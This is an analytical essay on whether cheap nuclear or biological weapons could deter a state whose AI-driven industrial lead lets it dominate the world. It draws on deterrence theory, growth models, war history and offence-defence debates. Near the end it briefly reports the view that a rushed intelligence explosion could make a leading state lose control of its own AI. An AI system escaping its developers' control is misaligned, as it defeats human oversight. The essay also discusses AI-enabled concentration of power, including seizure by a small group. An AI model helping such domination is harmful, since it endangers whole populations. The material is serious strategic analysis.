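# Could cheap nuclear and biological weapons cancel an industrial lead in AI?

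## The claim that cheap weapons cancel an industrial lead

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. For decades it has allowed some states to hold off far richer opponents, because an attacker that could win a conventional war might still lose its cities. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of how far this protection goes. Some researchers expect the country that leads in AI to automate both research and factory work and eventually produce many times more than any rival. That country might be able to dominate the rest, or a poorer great power might still hold it off with a few weapons that are cheap to make and hard to stop, such as a nuclear device hidden in a shipping container or an engineered pathogen.

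### Davidson and Winter-Levy

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argued that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, an early gap between countries widens until the leader produces more than 99% of world output. He tentatively concluded that the United States or China could probably do this, but only with a deliberate effort to keep its technology from spreading. The leader would trade, build and grow without using violence or breaking any international norm, and would end up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

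Davidson had said that he was setting military matters aside. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to him that his conclusion depends on them. Winter-Levy pointed out that the US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended on the size of its economy, because strong forces needed a large population and advanced industry. A nuclear arsenal that would survive an attack removes that dependence, and Winter-Levy argued that further growth in the richer economy does not restore it. Davidson posted the exchange and agreed that his essay had overlooked this, though he had counter-arguments.

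In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Winter-Levy gave the thousandfold figure for the United States and South Korea together, compared with North Korea. The exact ratio matters less than the fact that today's rich and poor nuclear states use weapons and sensors of roughly the same era. The North Korean precedent is therefore good evidence that wealth alone does not bring domination, but much weaker evidence about a leader whose wealth came with a lead of several decades in military technology.

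### Terms

In this section, the leader is the state ahead in AI and industrial output, and the trailing power is the rival great power behind it. An industrial lead is a large advantage in the capacity to produce physical goods, including weapons and the machines that make them. Davidson uses gross domestic product, which is only a rough guide to this capacity. He expects that most manufacturing would take place outside the United States even if American firms were far ahead in AI, unless there were a deliberate effort to prevent it. An industrial lead also differs from a single surprising invention. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions both possibilities, a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms every enemy system and a surge of productivity that shifts the distribution of power. The two could well arrive together, but a trailing power would have more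 time to respond to factories than to a secret breakthrough.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. A state can defend itself well enough to convince an adversary that an attack would fail (deterrence by denial), or it can threaten punishment so that even successful aggression seems not worthwhile (deterrence by punishment) (Defense Priorities, 2025). A hidden nuclear device can deter only by punishment. It cannot stop an invading army or shoot down a missile, and it benefits its owner only if the leading state fears it beforehand.

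A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive the attack. Nuclear strategists therefore emphasize a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security who writes with Winter-Levy, described it to 80,000 Hours as the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. States protect this ability by putting missiles in submarines, in hardened silos or on mobile trucks. Deterrence depends less on the total number of warheads than on how many an attacker must expect to leave intact.

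An *asymmetric weapon* costs its owner far less than it costs the opponent to stop it or absorb its effects. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. A defender with an economy the same size as the attacker's could not keep up. But a leader with 15 times the trailing power's economy could, and would have money left over, assuming that each side spends the same share of its output. A favourable cost ratio therefore offsets an industrial lead only if the ratio is larger than the lead, so the wider the gap between the two economies, the cheaper the weapon must be relative to the costs it imposes.

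### The argument in four premises

The case for the trailing power runs as follows.

1. The trailing power can afford the weapons.
2. The leader cannot stop them all.
3. The few that arrive do unacceptable harm.
4. The leader believes the threat to use them.

Therefore the leader cannot turn its lead into domination.

Whether a trailing power can afford these weapons depends at first on their absolute cost. If a country's share of world output falls from a fifth to a hundredth only because other economies have grown, it is no poorer than before, and its warheads cost it no more. North Korea maintains a nuclear arsenal on a tiny economy. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, attributes the small number of states with nuclear or biological weapons to technical, financial and logistical barriers and to efforts against proliferation, and warns that AI may lead to weapons that are both cheap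 and highly lethal. An established nuclear power has already overcome the barriers to building a bomb. The premise that a trailing power can afford the weapons therefore looks the safest of the four, at least for nuclear weapons and for as long as it needs only a fixed number of them. If the leader's defences keep improving, the trailing power will need more weapons, and relative wealth will begin to matter again.

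Cheap weapons come up in support of the claim that some weapons would always get through. Winter-Levy and Lalwani write mostly about submarines, mobile launchers and missiles, but Winter-Levy adds that a country with a perfect missile defence would still face other threats, including small nuclear devices that an enemy had smuggled in or placed in advance. He compares this with Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, which used weapons smuggled deep into Russia. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that reaches much gloomier conclusions for weak nuclear states, has a similar list and adds an engineered bioweapon as the resort of a truly desperate government. Both sources treat the cheap weapon as a fallback if missiles fail, and neither estimates its cost or how often a defender would find it. The Ukrainian case involved conventional weapons and a victim without an AI leader's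 means of surveillance, so it shows only that a great power can miss such an operation once.

The claim depends on how much harm a leading power would find unacceptable. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought on this to 80,000 Hours. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little of value, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, whose approach has long been US government policy, sees a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy thinks the threshold is political and can't be fixed in advance, because it depends on the stakes and on the psychology of particular leaders. The disagreement matters less for a large arsenal, but it is decisive for a handful of hidden devices, because a trailing power that relies on them can threaten the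 loss of a few cities and probably no more. If a leader would accept that loss in exchange for permanent supremacy, the devices would not cancel the lead even if they all worked.

For a threat to be believed, according to Defense Priorities, the adversary must perceive both the capability and the will to act, and must have an implicit assurance that it will not suffer if it holds back. Weapons hidden on the leader's soil meet these conditions poorly, because the leader cannot be deterred by a device it has never heard of and may mistake one it does know about for an attack already in progress. The threat is also hard to believe because carrying it out would bring ruin on the state that made it. Winter-Levy, drawing on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, answers that contests between nuclear states depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on a balance of power, so the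 side that cares more about the outcome, and will run the higher risk, tends to prevail. This favours a trailing power fighting for its existence much more than one with a lesser grievance.

All four premises have to be true of the same weapon at the same time. A state may credibly threaten to launch missiles that its rival can stop. A pathogen may be hard to stop, but the rival may doubt that a state would release it if doing so would also kill that state's own population.

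### The argument for the leader

Those who expect the lead to prevail can accept that the premises have held so far, but they attribute this largely to money. Pimpale lists what a disarming attack on a nuclear power would have to achieve, from finding every submarine to intercepting the missiles that survive. He maintains that nothing on the list is physically impossible, but that the scale required has been too expensive. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the leader's cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, while the rival's costs stayed the same. In his illustration, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops still costs $1 million, so the defender goes from spending ten times as much as the attacker on each missile to spending a tenth as much.

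The leader can then use its industry to support surveillance to find the rival's weapons, strikes to destroy them, and defences against the remainder. These reinforce one another, so none has to be perfect. A strike that misses a few missiles is good enough if interceptors catch those few. Pimpale's estimate does not even assume better robots, but others go further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" and quotes one of its best-known exponents, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Knowledge would grow along with output. In a thought experiment that is not meant as a forecast, OpenAI asks readers to consider a world in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. That would amount to a century of advances by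 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. In such a world, a submarine that is safe today might not be safe for its whole working life.

Pimpale's own evidence gives reason to doubt his tenfold figure. In the accounts of two rocket companies, he found that research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending and overheads another 21% or 22%. If AI removed both entirely, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible because the price of many components consists mostly of design and testing costs, but this part of the estimate is less certain.

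Speed is the main point of disagreement. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that deterrents only give a state time, which is useless to it without an AI industry of its own. It argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China would use its own AI to renew it, but that Russia, with almost no capacity to compete in AI, might become obsolete and eventually collapse. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that the outcome depends on whether the leader's progress outruns the rival's adaptation. They expect adaptation to do better than AI enthusiasts suppose, partly because many countermeasures are crude, such as decoy vehicles or netting over a road. Rivals could also see a vast new system of interceptors or ocean sensors being built. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises the related objection that even an early superintelligence,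 an AI far beyond human ability, might struggle to disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened.

The argument for the leader, as Pimpale presents it, leaves out weapons delivered by cargo or disease. His requirements cover early-warning systems, submarines, launchers, silos, missiles in flight and the moral taboo on nuclear use. A $100,000 interceptor can't stop a weapon hidden in a shipping container, and a satellite that can follow a submarine's wake can't detect an infection. The argument can be extended, since the same wealth could pay for inspection, sensors, vaccines and protected buildings, but whether AI lowers the cost of these defenses faster than the cost of the weapons is a separate question from the one about missiles.

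### Four meanings of "neutralise"

The claim that cheap weapons would cancel an industrial lead could mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

The claim that cheap weapons can prevent conquest is the most modest and the best supported. Leaders might plausibly risk everything to protect national territory or the survival of their government. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that if the United States lost the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) while nuclear deterrence held, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

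Coercion is harder to prevent because it includes sanctions, cyberattacks, blockades and demands about third countries, and a threat of mass killing is not credible against most of these. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A patient leader could exploit this with a series of demands, each too small to justify suicidal retaliation. The deterrent still sets an upper limit on coercion, so the leader would be taking a risk with each demand. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges that nobody can predict well at what point a demand becomes worth a nuclear war; a government may put up with a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions and cyber operations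 have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states on issues those states care about.

A third claim is that the weapons could destroy the leader's industry, and with it the lead. Deterrence does not require this, because it works by threatening what the leader values, above all its people. A few devices could kill enormous numbers while leaving most factories standing. The factories might also recover quickly. Davidson estimates that soon after artificial general intelligence arrives, physical capital would double in about a year. At that rate, an economy that lost a tenth of its capital would replace it in under two months if the attack did not disrupt growth itself. That is a generous assumption if the attack hit a port or a chip plant on which everything else relied. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* went further and argued that a dispersed AI industry, restored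 from backups, could tolerate almost any retaliation. The author replied that this depends on what the leader cares about, since a state that values its civilians remains easy to threaten however well its data centres survive.

The most ambitious claim, that cheap weapons would restore equality, has the least support. Russia's arsenal protects Russia today but does nothing to close the fifteenfold gap in output. An AI-driven boom would widen the gap, and the trailing power's trade, alliances and influence in world affairs would shrink with its relative size. Davidson's peaceful route is especially hard to deter, because a deterrent threat has to be tied to some act, such as an invasion, and the leader would be building factories and claiming resources in space. Davidson thinks claiming those resources could make a temporary lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches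 the Earth. A trailing power could threaten war over growth itself, but it would have to choose a moment to act, and at any given moment the leader would have good reason to doubt the threat.

### Great powers and terrorists

Container bombs and engineered diseases usually come up in discussions of terrorism, and conclusions about terrorism do not carry over to a contest between states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that powerful nations can deter one another in various ways, but that nobody can robustly deter non-state groups. Threats can deter a government because it has cities, armed forces and a future to lose, while a terrorist group may have none of these or may not care about losing them.

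Terrorists and states seeking to deter have nearly opposite aims. A terrorist group that wants slaughter or attention succeeds when its weapon goes off, but a state that wanted to deter has then failed completely and can expect to be destroyed in return. Unlike a terrorist group, the state needs to keep firm control of the weapon for years and to convince the leading state that it exists without giving it away. It also has far greater means, including laboratories, trained staff, intelligence services and in several cases finished warheads. The fact that terrorists have never set off a nuclear device is therefore weak evidence about what a great power could do. Anonymity may protect a terrorist group from reprisal, but if a state makes its threat anonymously, the leading state won't know whose territory to leave alone.

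## How an industrial lead in AI could become overwhelming power

No great power today out-produces its nearest rival many times over. The forecast that one soon could rests mainly on a process that *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes. Once robots can staff factories, the factories can build more and better robots, which build more factories, and physical output grows ever faster. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and hold its conclusions tentatively. They expect this growth to begin after an intelligence explosion, and to be slower than it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do most AI research. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost as soon as it exists, but millions of robots take years to build.

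### The three stages

In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs it. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch them, advise them in real time and replan whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, within a few years according to their online summary of *The Industrial Explosion*. The figure is the product of three guesses. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double output per worker. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could take up manual work, which might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to about ten. The threefold factor looks the weakest, because productive firms also tend to have better machines and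 better staff. Advice can't supply the machines, and the gain from better staff is already included in the first factor.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would collectively copy itself, with some machines making parts for others, rather than each robot copying itself. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it.

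He and Hadshar reach the one-year figure in two ways. The first compares manufacturing output with the capital used to produce it. In 2022 American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "billions", evidently by mistake). If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years. This is too optimistic because human labour accounts for about half the cost, but they expect running factories round the clock to outweigh this, and better management by AI to shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night to a high standard might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost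 in five months. New factories and rushed construction raise this to between one and two years, and cheaper cognitive labour brings it back down to about one. The agreement between the two methods supports the estimate less than it appears to, since both need large adjustments to arrive at a year, and the appendix to the same note ends by referring to "a few years".

Growth would then speed up, because producers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of the chemical, energy and electrical industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

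The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The estimate of how fast these machines could double in number comes from biology, where small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to build anything complex. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats take about six weeks. The estimated fastest doubling time is therefore days or weeks. These organisms show that matter can copy itself that quickly, but they give no reason to think that anything able to do so could also make turbines and missiles, so the third stage deserves much less weight than the second.

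Better evidence for the second stage came a year later. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder took the 2017 tables for 402 industries, replaced human workers with robots and computers, and calculated how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. With no new technology, this economy doubled about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a later instalment of his technical series, he let production methods improve and put the doubling time at four to eight months.

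Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. An automated economy could reinvest most of its output. But it would start with the wrong equipment, since existing industry makes plenty of consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The first-stage gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect within a few years is a tenfold rise in physical output, which takes more than three doublings and is hard to reconcile with Binder's results.

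### Why a small lead would grow

Fast growth alone does not give one country an advantage over another. If two economies double every year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson's argument in his Forethought essay depends on the stronger claim that larger economies would grow faster.

*The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth in the magazine Asterisk, uses standard growth theory to explain how AI could speed up growth. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can double its output by building a second copy of everything. It also doubles the resources available for research, and any number of people can use a new idea at once, so total output more than doubles. Until now a country could not simply buy more workers with the proceeds. With artificial general intelligence it could, and the added labour would produce still more output.

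Davidson represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. On this path an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table takes k as 0.01 and gives the leader a starting size of 2 and the follower a size of 1.

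| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

At t = 40 the leader's denominator is 1 − 0.01 × 2 × 40, or 0.2, so its output is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10. The follower's denominator is 0.6, which gives an output of 1.67. The lead has grown from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, although the follower has also grown throughout. At t = 49 the leader makes 98% of their joint output. A different k would change the dates but not the pattern.

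At t = 50 the leader's denominator reaches zero and the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible. The equation therefore applies only until physical limits slow the leader down, after which the follower would begin to close the gap.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The example treats each country as a closed economy. But countries that trade share machines, materials and ideas, and Davidson accepts that the relevant size is then that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all the other countries kept trading with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. He therefore thinks a power seeking dominance must start with more than half of world output. A bloc of that size could stop trading with the rest of the world and still outgrow it, so it could insist on terms of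 trade that preserved its lead.

A country that leads in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (This works if American output rises from a third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds of it, since eight times its current share of a quarter would be more than 100%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but an alliance might not hold together. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their partners, and partners who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid its regions to break away.

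No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines American firms could not quickly replace. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level everywhere. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. He considers a gradual separation more likely. But his calculation assumes that every country would lose the same proportion of its output. A bloc that contained ASML and the main chip factories would lose less than one that did not, so the leader's share could fall below half when it cut itself off.

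Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques from American companies, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the technology can also be stolen. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

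Commercial interest would spread the technology even without spies, because an American AI company would earn most by selling its systems to the many factories abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI instructs workers in German plants to build robots, and each generation of robots then builds the next there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many sales its own companies wanted to make, and accept a smaller economy in exchange for a larger share of the world economy. He thinks this could happen if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if a bloc of democracies extended today's limits on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. An industrial lead large enough to dominate others would therefore depend on policy as well as economics, and rivals would see it coming from years of export bans and broken trade ties.

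### Six months or fifty years

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed this in the comments on the Forethought essay. He argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering all happen at human speed and would hardly matter against an economy progressing at 100 times the normal pace. The leader would have replaced a product before foreign engineers worked out how it was made. At that pace, a six-month lead corresponds to 50 years of ordinary progress, and he invited readers to imagine any country's army fighting one from 50 years earlier. The reasoning resembles his earlier argument from history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He presented that argument as at best one among many, and later said he had found a big mistake in it.

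Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, so he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. Kokotajlo answered that a rival six months behind in an intelligence explosion would have far weaker AI. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly, and agreed that reverse engineering might then be too slow. But he expects improvements in software to run out eventually. Followers would then obtain AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if industrial growth still had years to go. Kokotajlo thinks the intelligence explosion and the industrial one would overlap, so the leader would own more than half of the world's useful capital before anyone caught up. He also expects a leader to use that time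 to hold its rivals back.

They disagree most about how fast factories can multiply. Davidson doubts that physical capital would double in less than three months so soon after the leap in software. If it doubles once a year, a country with a six-month head start and otherwise equal resources makes about 1.4 times as much as its rival. The multiple is 2.8 if capital doubles every four months, and it reaches 64 only if capital doubles every month. Binder's own example is a two-year lead, which yields four times the production. At the doubling times supported by real evidence, a six-month lead therefore does not produce overwhelming output. Kokotajlo can still argue from the quality of weapons instead of their quantity, and this is a serious reply, because a much better sensor or guidance system matters more than a few extra factories. But the leader would still have to test the new weapons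 and manufacture them in large numbers, and physical steps such as letting concrete set do not speed up as much as research does.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss another way of converting wealth into technology. Output has taken roughly 30 years to double in recent history, so a country with twice its rival's output might have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. This conversion could hold only for a leader that had stopped its technology from spreading, so it depends on the same contested premise about copying. It fails for existing economies such as the United States, which has 15 times Russia's output. That is almost four doublings, which would put the American armed forces more than a century ahead. Russia is nowhere near that far behind, because it draws on much the same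 world stock of knowledge.

### Reasons to expect less

Most economists do not expect AI to cause an industrial explosion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder cites Daron Acemoglu and puts their usual forecast at a few extra percentage points of growth at best, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies. He objects that such forecasts implicitly assume full automation will not happen. He concedes that this may be correct, but says it is a claim about technology, on which economists have no special authority. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's own analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. Even Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which is trying to automate all work, is wary of the language of explosions.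 He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "intelligence explosion" is about as useful a term as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution.

Several narrower objections concern bottlenecks. Some jobs may resist automation, but if people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, assuming they could learn the work, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Computer chips are harder to judge. A commenter on Part 1 argued that the industry is so complex, and its lead times so long, that spending more money may not expand it quickly. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he had not yet studied the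 question in detail and said he might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

Demand is also unlikely to limit output much, especially in a contest between states. People may keep wanting human singers and childminders, and they can use only so many cars. But *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) separates incomes from production, arguing that a taste for human services could keep wages high while the output of every other good kept doubling. Governments have little reason to prefer shells, drones and interceptors made by people, and two frightened governments could absorb almost any quantity of them.

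Robotics is the more serious doubt, because as of 2026 AI had advanced much further in research than in physical work. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. For physical work, he reports only that robots now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming at $20,000 for a full-sized one, but a low price is little evidence of how much work a machine can do. Binder also says that current AI is not close to general intelligence and that his attempts to automate his own job failed. He argues that robots lack competent control, which AI is getting better at. Hardware isn't the obstacle, he says, because industrial arms have exceeded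 human strength and precision for over half a century, and remote operators have long performed surgery and built underwater structures through machines. This is a good reason to expect capable robots eventually, but factories could still be automated years later than research.

The country that leads in AI might not be the one that gains most from automated factories. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to general AI and still achieve industrial dominance. China would be the obvious candidate. Leopold Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that over the previous decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. Binder lacked reliable Chinese data but expected an automated Chinese economy to grow somewhat faster than an American one. If different countries held the two leads, neither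 would have the overwhelming power that the argument requires.

### From output to victory

Binder expects military power to follow if one state comes to produce several times as much as its rival, because an automated economy could outproduce any opponent in every kind of weapon and would need no arms workers and few soldiers. A small country with such an economy could field more firepower than a populous one without it.

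Arming early would slow the leader's growth, however, because robots that make shells are not making more robots. By Binder's figures, an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months instead of every year, whether the other half went to consumers or to the army. A leader that wanted the largest possible arsenal in ten years would therefore build few weapons in the first five. During those years its advantage would be mostly in machine tools and power stations, and a rival that expected to lose later would have the most reason to act.

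American production in the Second World War is the classic case for the link between output and victory, though the timing fits the theory less well. American factories built roughly 300,000 military aircraft, about four times as many as Japan's, and Japan could not replace the ships and trained pilots it lost. But the United States won the battle of Midway in June 1942 with carriers it had built before it entered the war. The first of the Essex-class carriers, which it ordered in 1940, did not see combat until the late summer of 1943. Although the American economy was several times the size of Japan's, and Japan had no means of striking American cities, the United States took more than three and a half years to force a surrender. Total output limited what each country could build, but a good deal also depended on what its government chose to make and how simply it made it. In 1942 the Soviet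 Union made less than half as much steel as Germany but built more than twice as many tanks.

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as a case in which technology mattered more than numbers. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, long-prepared defences and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20- to 30-year technological lead in guided weapons, sensors and aircraft, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage.

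The example supports him on battle but is weaker evidence about domination. Iraq fought in open desert, without nuclear weapons or an ally willing to defend it, and the coalition's aim was to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. American forces overthrew him in a few weeks in 2003, but then spent years fighting insurgents who had no air force and hardly any industry. One war is also weak evidence for a rule about how many years of lead are enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive, since a rival only slightly behind would have nearly the same capabilities. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On that view, military strength still depends on large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress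 in robotics would limit those numbers. They add that a rushed intelligence explosion makes the leading state more likely to lose control of its own AI, which would prevent it from dominating other states.

Richer states have often failed to defeat much poorer ones. In Korea, Chinese troops fought the United States to an armistice close to the original border, although the United States had the world's largest economy and an atomic arsenal, which China lacked. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, and Afghan fighters outlasted first the Soviet Union and then the Americans. Outside supplies explain part of this. Hanoi received arms from Moscow and Beijing, so the gap in production between the two sides was smaller than the gap between the American and North Vietnamese economies. The richer side was also fighting for a goal that wasn't vital to it, so it held back some of its force and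 withdrew when its losses outweighed the value of the goal.

That second explanation would apply less to a leader with an automated army. The United States and the Soviet Union withdrew partly because their soldiers were dying, and a leader that fought with machines would lose mostly equipment, which its factories could replace. Cheap drones could also watch countryside that no occupying army has had enough soldiers to hold. Willingness to suffer would then protect a poorer country less than it protected North Vietnam, unless that country could also seriously harm the leader's own territory. Neither the North Vietnamese nor the Afghans could do that to their opponents.

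## Offence-defence balance and the cost of stopping a weapon

A poorer country can harm the leader's territory only if some of its weapons get through, and a leader with enormous factories could build many defences. Whether it could build enough depends on how much it costs to stop a weapon compared with building one. Strategists discuss this as part of the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

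### Taking land and inflicting pain

The modern debate goes back to a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) identifies two separate questions in that article: how much a dollar of attack achieves against a dollar of defence, and how much a country gains by moving first. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) uses only the first. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

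Glaser and Kaufmann were replying to critics who said the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Lieber (2000) raised a different objection in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, which examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He accepted that technology can occasionally favour one side, but concluded that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Coletta, of the US Air Force Academy, reviewed Lieber's later book and thought a more practical version of the theory might still be useful for deterrence policy, but that it would have to explain under what conditions anyone can engineer technology to preserve peace.

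Lieber's finding weakens the theory as a whole more than it weakens its use here, because he was testing whether the balance explains the outbreak of war. Whether a very rich state can stop a particular weapon is a narrower question, and planners can at least estimate the costs. But such estimates have a poor record. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to the defender.

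The definitions also assume that the attacker wants land, so they fit weapons of punishment badly. An army that stops nine tenths of an invading force has usually won and can deal with the rest behind its lines, but a city that stops nine out of ten nuclear warheads is still in ruins. Nuclear missiles are very hard to stop, which seems to favour the attacker, yet a secure second strike makes its owner about as safe from invasion as superb fortifications would. A weapon can therefore favour attack when the aim is to cause harm and favour defence when the aim is to hold territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid this confusion by defining a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In the case of the trailing power's deterrent, that power aims to land at least a few very destructive weapons, and the leader aims to stop nearly all of them.

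### The price of each extra weapon

The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender must spend to neutralise one extra unit of spending by the attacker. A high ratio favours the attacker, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's measure. Pimpale traces the idea to the Cold War debate over ballistic missile defence. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan on arms control, turned it into a test for the missile shield that Reagan wanted. The shield had to be able to survive an attack and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that extra defence had to cost the United States less than the missiles needed to overcome it would cost the Soviet Union. If the shield failed this test, the Soviet Union could build more missiles, and both countries would be poorer and no safer.

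The first interceptor in a system is far more expensive than the thousandth, because no interceptor is of use until the radars, satellites and command centres are in place. Nitze's test compares only costs at the margin, meaning the cost of the next step on each side, so a shield could pass it and still be too expensive to begin.

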